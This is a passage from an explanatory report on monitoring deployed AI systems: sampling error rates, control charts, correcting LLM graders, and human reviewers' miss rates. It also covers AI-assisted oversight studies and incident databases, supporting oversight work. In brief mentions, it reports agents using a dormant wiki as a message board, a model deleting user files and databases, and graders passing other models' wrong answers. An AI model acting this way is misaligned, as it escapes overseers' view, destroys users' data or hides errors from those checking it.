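A more reliable method starts with a log of every case, including the input, the output, the action taken and the version of the model and its instructions. Each week the operator draws a random sample from the log, and reviewers label each sampled case right or wrong by a written standard. The operator uses the share of wrong cases to estimate the error rate and compares it with earlier weeks. If the rate has risen, the operator has to find the cause, fix it and correct the cases it affected.

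The log should also record the exposure, here the total number of cases. As in testing before release, the sample has to be random rather than drawn from complaints or from cases where the agent was unsure.

If 10 cases in a sample of 500 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. The width of this interval depends on the sample size and hardly at all on whether the agent handled 20,000 cases or two million, so a large operator doesn't need to review many more cases than a small one. But the interval is too wide to distinguish 2% from 3% in a single week, so the operator has to combine evidence from several weeks.

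### Fixed limits and cumulative sums

The simplest alarm is a fixed limit on each week's error count. At a 2% error rate, a weekly sample of 500 contains 10 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3.13. The limit is often set three standard deviations above the average, which here is 19.4, so 20 or more errors trigger the alarm. If the error rate rises to 3%, the average rises to 15, but each week still has only a 12% chance of reaching 20 errors, so the alarm takes about eight weeks on average to trigger.

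A fixed limit uses only the latest week's count. Five weeks in a row with about 15 errors each would be strong evidence of a change, but none of them would trigger the alarm.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from week to week. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page and gives a standard form of the rule. In this example it is

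S = max(0, previous S + errors − 12.5)

with an alarm when S reaches 12. The reference value of 12.5 is halfway between the 10 errors expected at 2% and the 15 expected at 3%. While the rate stays at 2%, S loses 2.5 a week on average and keeps returning to zero. At 3% it gains 2.5 a week. If the weekly counts are 14, 17, 13, 16 and 15, for example, S goes from 1.5 to 6, 6.5, 10 and 12.5, and the alarm comes in the fifth week.

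The table compares the two rules, assuming independent errors and a cumulative sum that starts at zero.

| | Fixed limit (20 or more errors) | Cumulative sum (alarm at 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms, at 2% | about 320 weeks (6 years) | about 930 weeks (18 years) |
| Average wait after a rise to 3% | 8.2 weeks | 5.4 weeks |
| Average wait after a rise to 5% | 1.1 weeks | 1.5 weeks |

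The cumulative sum detects the small rise faster than the fixed limit and is less prone to false alarms. At 200 extra errors a week, about 1,080 extra errors occur before the cumulative sum triggers an alarm, compared with about 1,650 for the fixed limit. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect declining performance, also recommends the cumulative sum for subtle, gradual changes. The fixed limit is slightly faster after a large jump, so an operator may want both.

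Correlated errors make either alarm less reliable. Pan and colleagues found that monthly disengagements of Waymo's test cars had about twice the variance that independent events would have. If the weekly error counts here had the same excess variance, the fixed limit would give a false alarm about every 33 weeks instead of every 320 (assuming the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common model for clustered counts). An operator should therefore set limits from the variation in its own past counts, using only periods when nothing was going wrong.

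### Labels that arrive late or never

These waiting times assume that reviewers can label a case in the week it happens. A reviewer can check a refund against the company's policy at once, but it may take months to learn whether a forecast that a patient will recover was right. If labels arrive 13 weeks late, the refund agent makes another 2,600 extra errors during the delay, which matters far more than the choice between the two charts. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that true outcomes after release are often delayed, costly or unavailable.

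Errors are hardest to monitor when a decision prevents anyone from seeing its outcome, as when a bank refuses a loan. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications and approves 7,000, of which 210 end in default. Those 210 approvals were mistakes, but anywhere from zero to all 3,000 of the refusals could also have been mistakes. The bank's overall error rate is therefore between 2.1% and 32.1%, and collecting more repayment records will not narrow that range.

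The observed outcomes can even improve as the decisions get worse. If the bank's model becomes stricter and approves only 5,000 of the same applicants, of whom 100 default, the default rate falls from 3% to 2%. But the 2,000 people it now turns away include 1,890 who would have repaid.

The bank can get the missing labels by approving, at random, some applicants it would otherwise refuse, as suggested earlier for seasonal workers. If it had approved 100 of the original 3,000 refused applicants and 80 had repaid, it could estimate that between 71% and 87% of the 3,000 were creditworthy, but the other 20 would have defaulted. A hospital cannot withhold treatment at random in the same way, so some decision systems will never have complete labels.

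### Correcting an automated grader

People are too slow to check every case, so many operators use a language model as a grader. Its errors bias the count. Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of right outputs that it passes. The flagged cases are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

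Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in this way:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of outputs, the true error rate is 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6%. More than half of the flags are false alarms, as in the benefit-fraud example.

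The direction of the bias depends on the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that. The grader in the refund example overstates the error rate below about 13% and understates it above that, so an operator who relied on raw flags would underestimate a system's decline.

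Operators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a set of outputs that both people and the grader have labelled. In one example, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 such outputs are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide is useful for a model that is right about half the time, but not for error rates near 2%. By their variance formula, a calibration set of 300 correct and 100 incorrect outputs would leave a margin of about 2.5 points either side of the 2.6% estimate, even if the grader had checked an unlimited number of cases. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take more than 7,000 hand-labelled correct outputs, whereas people could get the same precision without the grader by labelling about 3,900 random cases.

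When errors are rare, a grader is more useful for choosing which cases people check. Suppose reviewers label 250 cases the grader flagged and 250 it didn't, and the operator weights the results by the size of each group. The margin of error is then about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 500 cases drawn at random. The operator doesn't need to know the grader's accuracy for this estimate, because people check both groups.

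A grader can also help detect changes in the error rate. If it checks all 20,000 cases each week and its accuracy stays constant, any mistake in the calibration affects every week alike, and a one-point rise in the true error rate should be visible within a week or two. But if the grader's specificity falls from 97% to 96% while the true rate stays at 2.6%, the corrected rate rises to about 3.9%, so an update to the grader could look like a serious decline in the system it checks.

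Published work often assumes that the grader's accuracy stays constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. The researchers measured its sensitivity (87%) and specificity (97%) on 164 pairs, then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. They acknowledge that this assumes both figures hold for the full set. The specificity estimate came from only 94 pairs, so its 95% interval runs from about 91% to 99%. In the refund example, a 5% flagged rate would then be consistent with anything from no errors to an error rate of about 5%.

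*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. It also warns that one calibration is valid for several models only if the grader is equally accurate on all of them. An operator who changes models should therefore recalibrate the grader before comparing the old error rate with the new one.

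### Subgroups and costly errors

An overall error rate can hide a serious decline in performance for a small group. If 5% of customers write in Spanish and the error rate on their requests rises from 2% to 10%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.4%. Dolin and colleagues make the same point about patients and argue that hospitals should monitor subgroups separately.

Monitoring each subgroup separately takes many labels. Labeling 500 cases a week for each of 20 subgroups requires 10,000 labels, while splitting a single sample of 500 evenly among them gives each subgroup 25 cases and an average of only 0.5 errors. Separate monitoring also increases false alarms. With 20 fixed limits, the company would get one about every 16 weeks, and staff who investigate enough of them may stop taking real alarms seriously.

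Raising the limit from 20 errors to 23 would cut false alarms to about one every four years across all the groups, but a real rise from 2% to 3% in one group would take about 33 weeks to trigger the alarm. The cumulative sum can reduce false alarms with much less delay. Raising its alarm level from 12 to 19 makes them roughly 20 times rarer in each group, and the average wait for an alarm after such a rise grows only from about five weeks to about eight.

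*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used a cumulative sum to monitor the performance of a mammogram model in under-represented groups. The researchers simulated drift by feeding the model batches of images increasingly different from its training data. This shows how the method can be applied, but not how often it would raise false alarms in a clinic. For systems with many monitors, Dolin and colleagues suggest statistical procedures that limit the share of alarms that are false, rather than treating each monitor in isolation.

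Sampling can also concentrate on the cases where an error would cost the most. Suppose 400 of the agent's 20,000 weekly refunds exceed $500. A random sample of 500 refunds would include about 10 of these large ones. If the company instead samples 250 large refunds and 250 others, and finds 10 errors in the first group and five in the second, it can estimate that about 4% of large refunds and 2% of the others are wrong.

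The raw error rate in this sample, 15 in 500 or 3%, overestimates the agent's overall error rate. Each large refund in the sample represents 1.6 cases and each other refund represents 78.4. The sample contains 10 errors in large refunds and 5 in other refunds, so the estimated total is 10 × 1.6 + 5 × 78.4 = 408 errors, or about 2% of all cases. This estimate is less precise than one from a random sample, because half the labels went to 2% of the cases. The lower precision is acceptable if large refunds account for most of the possible loss.

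### Changes in inputs and changes in errors

Operators who lack timely labels often monitor the system's inputs instead. According to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), these methods rely on the assumption that a change in the inputs or in the distribution of predictions indicates a possible decline in performance. However, either can change without a decline in performance, and performance can also decline when neither changes.

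If a shop starts selling in a new country, its refund requests will look different, so a monitor that tracks inputs could raise a false alarm even if the agent handles the requests as well as before. If the shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30 and nobody updates the agent's instructions, many of the agent's decisions will be wrong, but the monitor won't detect the problem at first because the requests will look the same.

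Dolin and colleagues therefore propose separate statistical tests for the two kinds of change. One test compares the data before and after release. If it finds a difference, another checks whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance, such as the smallest decline that would matter to patients. The data test can include true outcomes as well as inputs, and it must include them to detect a change like the new refund period. Including outcomes again requires labels, and Dolin and colleagues list the shortage of labels as an unsolved problem at every stage.

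Input monitoring is still worth having because it takes little effort and gives results immediately. It is most useful for deciding when to label more cases from the traffic that has changed.

Another check that takes little effort is to run a fixed set of cases with known answers every day. Pan and colleagues list errors on such sentinel cases among the signs of drift. A drop in the score shows at once that an update has damaged the system, but the set does not reveal new kinds of request, and its answers go out of date when the rules change.

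### Integrity checks

Some errors break a rule that software can test without knowing the right answer. For example, the lines of an invoice must add up to its total, the refunds an agent records must match the money that left the company's account, and a reorganised ledger must contain as many entries as before. Since these tests need no labels, the operator can run them on every case and catch an error before the next person uses the record.

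An operator could also have the model undo an edit, as in the DELEGATE-52 tests, on a copy of a live document and compare the result with the original. However, the document would still pass this check if the model made neither the edit nor the reversal.

Integrity checks detect only the errors that break the chosen rule. Robodebt's averaged incomes added up to the correct annual total, so a reconciliation against tax records would have missed the error. Comparing the averages with actual pay for each fortnight would have revealed it immediately. The most useful rules therefore test something as close as possible to what the decision depends on.

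### What deployers do and find hard

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed people working on 86 deployed systems. Of the 31 who answered the evaluation question, 74% said they relied on people to check outputs and 52% said they used a model to grade them. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring in production and comparisons between versions.

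Every interviewed team with an automated grader also used human reviewers. Some sent answers with low confidence scores to experts and checked a random share of the high-confidence ones. Without the random share, nobody would find out when the grader was confident but wrong. Labels can also arrive late, as with an AI insurance agent described in the interviews, whose mistakes became known only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

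These figures come from teams that volunteered, many of them through the researchers' professional networks, and the survey ended in October 2025. Monitoring may be weaker in medicine. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after release, though tools without a published plan may still have some monitoring.

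NIST's report gives the fullest account of what deployers find difficult. NIST staff held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants from government, companies and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants said they lacked reliable answers to check outputs against, and some did not know how to set a baseline or how large a change should trigger action. One asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Others asked how often to check and what to do after finding an anomaly.

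Several of the problems were organisational. Different parts of a system may keep separate logs, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened in one case. Participants also mentioned the cost of human review, the shortage of qualified staff and the lack of incentives to report bad results. The NIST report collects opinions and does not measure how common each problem is. Both control charts described above require a baseline, so the most urgent need for deployers who cannot set one is probably a regular random sample with consistent labels.

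Detection can be slow even at a leading developer. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently worsened the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. The problem at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had found the causes by 12 September.

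Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as explaining the delay partly by its evaluations, which did not capture the decline users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Those controls protect users but leave a company dependent on the people who complain. Asking some users in advance for permission to review a random sample of their conversations would reduce the conflict between privacy and monitoring, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

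In the other episode, users complained for six weeks in the spring of 2026 about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three unrelated product changes. Each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the API, through which other companies' software uses the models, was not affected. A daily test run through the API would therefore have missed the problems, which is a good reason to sample from the product people use.

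In both cases complaints revealed the problem, perhaps because many of these users were programmers who could see their code fail. People who receive a slightly wrong refund or an incomplete medical note are less likely to notice. The published accounts don't include weekly error rates, so readers can't tell how much sooner random sampling would have detected the problem.

### Single disasters and shared mistakes

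A control chart does not protect against a single catastrophic error. If reviewers label a random 500 of 20,000 cases, each case has a 2.5% chance of being sampled. If the agent mistakenly pays out $1 million, the reviewers will probably never see that payment, and if they do, it will add one to the error count, the same as a $5 mistake. A monitor that gives more weight to costly errors would react more strongly, but only after the money was gone. Pan and colleagues, in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend an independent check that the agent cannot disable and that approves or blocks each consequential action before it takes effect.

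Monitoring also misses any error that the labels share with the system. If reviewers apply the same wrong rule as the system, the measured error rate can be close to zero while most decisions are wrong. The same happens when a grader makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. Kim and colleagues found that models marked other models' wrong answers as right. Correcting the grader against human labels helps only where people recognise the error, and human reviewers miss some errors too.

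When the labels used to check a system share its mistake, auditors need evidence from outside the system to find it, because every label added to the sample repeats the mistake. Recalculating Robodebt's debts from the same averaged incomes would have confirmed nearly all of them, but auditors could have seen from a few dozen people's payslips that many of the debts did not exist.

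## What human reviewers catch and miss

Random samples, calibrated graders and checkpoints all rely at some stage on a person to recognise errors. People are worse at this when errors are rare, and sometimes also when an AI system helps them.

### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005 the vision researchers Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had untrained observers look for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. The observers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the bags did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this higher miss rate for rare targets the low-prevalence effect.

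Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Breast screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read only those 100 cases, so half the cases they saw had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during routine work than in the later reading.

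People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found this change when targets were rare, but people's ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change.

Reviewers trade missed errors against false alarms, as in the benefit-fraud example. Suppose that how suspicious cases look follows one bell curve for sound cases and another for faulty ones, with the two curves three standard deviations apart. A reviewer with a threshold halfway between them misses 7% of the errors and wrongly flags 7% of the sound cases. Raising the threshold by about one standard deviation increases the misses to 30% but cuts the false alarms to 0.7%. In 1,000 cases with 10 errors, the reviewer then makes about 10 mistakes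 in total instead of 67. The higher threshold is better unless a missed error does more than about 25 times as much harm as a false alarm, as a severe one easily could.

The pooled effect may be too large, because Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on an experiment with 60 people.

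People also miss many errors in AI-written text. In a study cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, even though about a quarter of the ratings they checked were wrong, and they wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They did not always act on the errors they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and in 17% of the others.

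### Reviewers with AI assistance

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistance helps people judge questions that matter for AI oversight, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is unsafe. Sampura Research led the study, with co-authors from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute. The study collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from 416 paid online raters.

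Some raters answered alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale, in random order and without the model's confidence. A third condition used Google's Gemini, which split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

The researchers counted the AI as wrong when the model's answer, collected separately, disagreed with the answer key. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, raters were right 36.7% of the time alone and 20.6% of the time with its suggestions. On the questions Gemini got wrong, the share fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The table converts the Sonnet results into counts per 1,000 questions.

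| | Raters alone | Raters with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right where Sonnet was also right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
| Right where Sonnet was wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| Right in total | 625 | 617 |

With Sonnet's suggestions, the raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, but they became much less useful as a check. They gained 48 right answers on questions Sonnet already had right and lost 56 on questions it had wrong, where they could have corrected it. They also missed 18.8% of the unsafe plans with the suggestions, up from 10.3% without them.

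These percentages are not catch rates in the usual sense. The unassisted raters solved the problems themselves without seeing an AI answer, and the assisted raters may not have seen the wrong answer that the researchers had collected separately. Both assistants worked without web search, while the models used for comparison could search on two of the eight sets of questions. On one of those sets, Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 percentage points.

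The study also cannot establish that assistance caused the decline, because its records do not show that the researchers assigned raters to conditions at random. Only 11 people judged the agents' plans unassisted. An earlier experiment, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), used 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing two AI answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but neither helped nor hurt significantly when it was wrong.

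Other forms of assistance work better. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt-collection cases met legal requirements, with help from an assistant that cited the relevant documents. They made 47% to 62% fewer errors on three of the requirements and finished 24% to 34% sooner. Citations help reviewers check an answer instead of mainly choosing one from a list.

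### What checking costs

Checking is worthwhile only if it prevents more loss than it costs:

error probability × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of review

If 2% of outputs contain an error, reviewers catch half of those errors, and each uncaught error costs $100, then checking an output is worth at most $1, or two minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour. False alarms lower that limit. If reviewers catch 44% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of correct outputs, as in EduPanel, and each false alarm costs $5 to resolve, the limit falls to 39 cents.

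For hypothetical systems A and B, a check that catches half of the errors is worth five cents per output, which pays for six seconds of the same reviewer's time. Nobody can review every output of either system for that amount.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a worker should spend checking. In this model, V minutes of checking find an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. If an error that gets through costs L minutes and repairing one costs R minutes, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below

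q† = κ/(L − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, L at 600 and R at 10, the threshold q† is about 0.85%. When the error rate is above q†, the best checking time is κ × ln(error rate/q†), which is about 12 minutes for a 10% error rate and 4 minutes for a 2% rate. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished drafts still contain an error. A better AI system therefore saves checking time but doesn't improve the finished work until it is good enough to use unchecked. Showing that it is good enough takes 352 checked drafts without an error, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

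Few studies measure how long checking takes. OpenAI said that models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its test of models on professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo reanalyses GDPval and finds that GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast when an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures. Review alone takes about 28% as long as doing the task by hand, so even an instant, perfect model could not make this workflow more than 3.6 times as fast.

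Lijo also reanalyses METR's study of experienced software developers, who took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025. That figure measures time on the whole task, not just checking. Both results involve models from 2025, and newer models may need less correction.

Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, argues that people know when they have finished writing something but not when they have checked it enough (reported in Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*). This is a plausible reason why checking takes so long. According to its headline, the article shows errors erasing AI's productivity gains, but it gives no measurements of time.

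### When better systems do more harm

Cook argues in *The valley of medium reliability* that "pretty good AI" is dangerous because people come to rely on it, while clumsy AI is not. He gives examples, such as drivers who trusted satellite navigation too early, but no data.

More errors can get past reviewers when a system has a lower error rate, but only if reviewers miss a much larger share of them. The share of outputs with an undetected error is the error rate times the share of errors that reviewers miss. If the error rate falls to a fifth of what it was, more errors get through only if reviewers miss more than five times as large a share as before. For example, if a system has a 10% error rate and reviewers miss 10% of its errors, 1% of its outputs have an undetected error. If a better system has a 2% error rate but reviewers miss 70% of its errors, 1.4% of its outputs do.

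The low-prevalence effect alone doesn't meet this condition. In the 2005 experiment, targets became 50 times rarer but the miss rate rose only about fourfold, so the share of bags with an undetected target fell from 3.5% to 0.3%.

Over-reliance could cause more errors to go out even when a system improves. Suppose a worker in Lijo's model knows that a system errs 20% of the time and checks accordingly, so 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A new version errs 5% of the time, but the worker believes the rate is 0.5% and stops checking. Now 5% of drafts go out with an error, about six times as many as before, because the worker's trust has grown faster than the system's reliability. If the worker underestimated both error rates by the same factor, the better system would not lead to more errors going out.

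Several theoretical papers describe how this could happen. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people abruptly reduce their effort once reliability passes a threshold, and productivity falls. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which stronger AI makes it harder for employers to pay people to stay vigilant. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that a more capable AI can make a team less accurate when people treat its evidence as independent of their own and so count any shared evidence twice.

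The experimental evidence is more limited. Lijo cites a study of consultants given a task chosen to be just beyond the AI's abilities. Those with AI were faster but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. In Lijo's own experiment, an AI reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when it was told an error rate ten times too low, and in none when it was told the true rate. The first result shows over-reliance on a single system and the second concerns AI reviewers, so neither establishes that people let more errors through as a system improves.

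A more reliable AI system can reduce total harm even if it is far from perfect. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that if a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 60%, both will miss 8%, and that this falls to 6% if the AI catches 70%. The calculation assumes that their errors are independent. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unassisted raters were wrong on 37.5% of questions and Sonnet on 34.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of questions, but both were wrong on 22%.

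Many people never check an AI system's answers. Every error already gets past them, so halving the error rate halves the harm if use and severity stay the same. Cook's warning applies mainly where people had been checking effectively, such as in hospitals and accounts departments.

### Seeded errors

An organisation can make errors seem more common to reviewers by planting known ones among the real cases. Many countries require this at airports, where the Threat Image Projection system adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags, and screeners learn afterwards that the weapons were fake.

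In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with planted targets to the 250 real ones and gave feedback on the added displays, detection of the real targets improved without a significant rise in false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. A company that plants only wrong figures in the material its reviewers check may therefore do little to help them notice omissions.

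Known cases also helped in a field experiment with 290 people who labelled images of blood cells, reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026). Of the unlabelled images, 20% showed cancerous cells. Raising their share among the known cases from 20% to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, was larger when people received feedback after every case, probably because feedback on ordinary cases kept showing them that targets were rare. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone.

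Planted errors also measure the catch rate, which the cost formula requires. If reviewers find 60 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 69%. The organisation has to remove the planted errors before anyone uses the work.

### Second readers

The evidence on second readers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

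How many errors a group of reviewers catches depends heavily on how the organisation combines their answers. In older data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. Voting increases misses when most people miss the target. If a single flag is enough to trigger a closer look, two independent reviewers who each catch half the errors will together catch 75%. But if each wrongly flags 10% of sound cases, together they will flag 19%.

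A second reader helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the AI reviewers together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (0.60), so a person may add more as a second reader than another model would.

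### Selective review

Nobody appears to have tested a policy of reviewing only irreversible actions, but the cost formula supports it. Suppose system B's million-dollar failure can occur only when it irreversibly deletes or sends something, which it does in one output in 10,000. Each of those outputs then has a one-in-1,000 chance of failure, and a check that catches half of failures is worth up to $500, compared with five cents for an average output. That could justify a more thorough check, such as rerunning the calculation or phoning the customer.

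Such a policy would miss small errors that accumulate, so the organisation would still need to sample everything else at random. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the danger of reviewing only selected cases, using a simulation of US food-aid payments. When people reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions reached the target error rate, depending on how many of the detectable errors the AI flagged. Adding ordinary review raised the number to between 25 and 27.

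### Showing uncertainty and evidence

Displaying a model's confidence would help if low confidence reliably marked wrong answers. Shi and colleagues found that a right answer received a higher confidence score than a wrong one 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tested rules for deciding whether to follow the person or the model, across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

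Reviewers' uncertainty has proved more useful. Epping and colleagues asked some participants for the probability that a cell was cancerous, instead of a yes or no. When 20% of the known cases were cancerous, combining nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Combining nine probabilities, after correcting them against the known cases, missed about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. The method needs several reviewers per case, which few organisations could afford for routine work.

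An option that needs fewer resources is to show reviewers the evidence before the AI's verdict. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. They also suggest asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them any advice, but they have not yet tested this.

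## Incident reporting and the pooling of small events

Some errors that reviewers miss are discovered months later, when someone complains or a company searches its old records. Incident reports let others who run or regulate similar systems learn about these errors. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have done so. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both, which makes sense if the aim is to learn from events before anyone is hurt.

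### From event to report

An error is reported only if someone notices it, attributes it to an AI system, judges it serious enough to report, and files the report. Suppose AI systems make 10,000 harmful errors in a year. If people notice 30% of them, attribute 40% of those to AI, judge 20% of those serious enough to report, and file reports on 25% of those, only 60 errors would be reported. Nobody knows the real shares, but even at 70% for every step, about three quarters of the errors would go unreported.

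People are least likely to notice an error when nothing looks wrong, as with an omission from a medical note. They also can't attribute an error to software if they don't know software was involved, which is common among rejected job applicants. Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, knew because her urologist's clinic had asked her to consent to an AI transcript. The AI scribe reportedly added a false claim to her record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. Her case is number 1695 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms.

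The person deciding whether an error is serious enough to report usually sees only one case. A clerk who finds a $20 error will correct it and move on, even if the same fault has affected 5,000 other customers. Filing a report also takes time, mostly benefits strangers and may bring bad publicity. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks that the company's agents were using a dormant German wiki as a message board. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September 2026, after the Reuters report.

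The shares also change over time. After a well-publicised scandal, people blame AI for a larger share of the errors they notice and report a larger share of the errors they blame on it. If both shares double, the 60 reports become 240, although the systems make errors no more often than before.

### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD runs a separate monitor based on news articles. Its monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, and the recent monthly average was above 300. The OECD counts about as many incidents in a month as the AI Incident Database does in a year, but this difference reflects how each collects its cases more than how often AI fails.

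Many entries in the AI Incident Database are not errors by AI systems. In September 2026 its front page showed five incidents. Two were about police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women, one was about a man accused of making sexual deepfakes, and one was about an attacker who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a stabbing. Only the fifth, Green's case, clearly involved a system that went wrong rather than a person who misused one. One of the police cases rests on an October 2022 article that the database added in September 2026, so counting incidents by the date they were added would put it in the wrong year.

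The OECD's monitor is broader still. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an incident in the ordinary sense. *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) is a company's warning about possible harm, which the monitor labels a hazard. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) is about a reorganisation, included, according to the monitor's AI-written explanation, because less oversight could make future incidents more likely. Such entries help people follow news about AI risk, but counting them does not give the number of failures.

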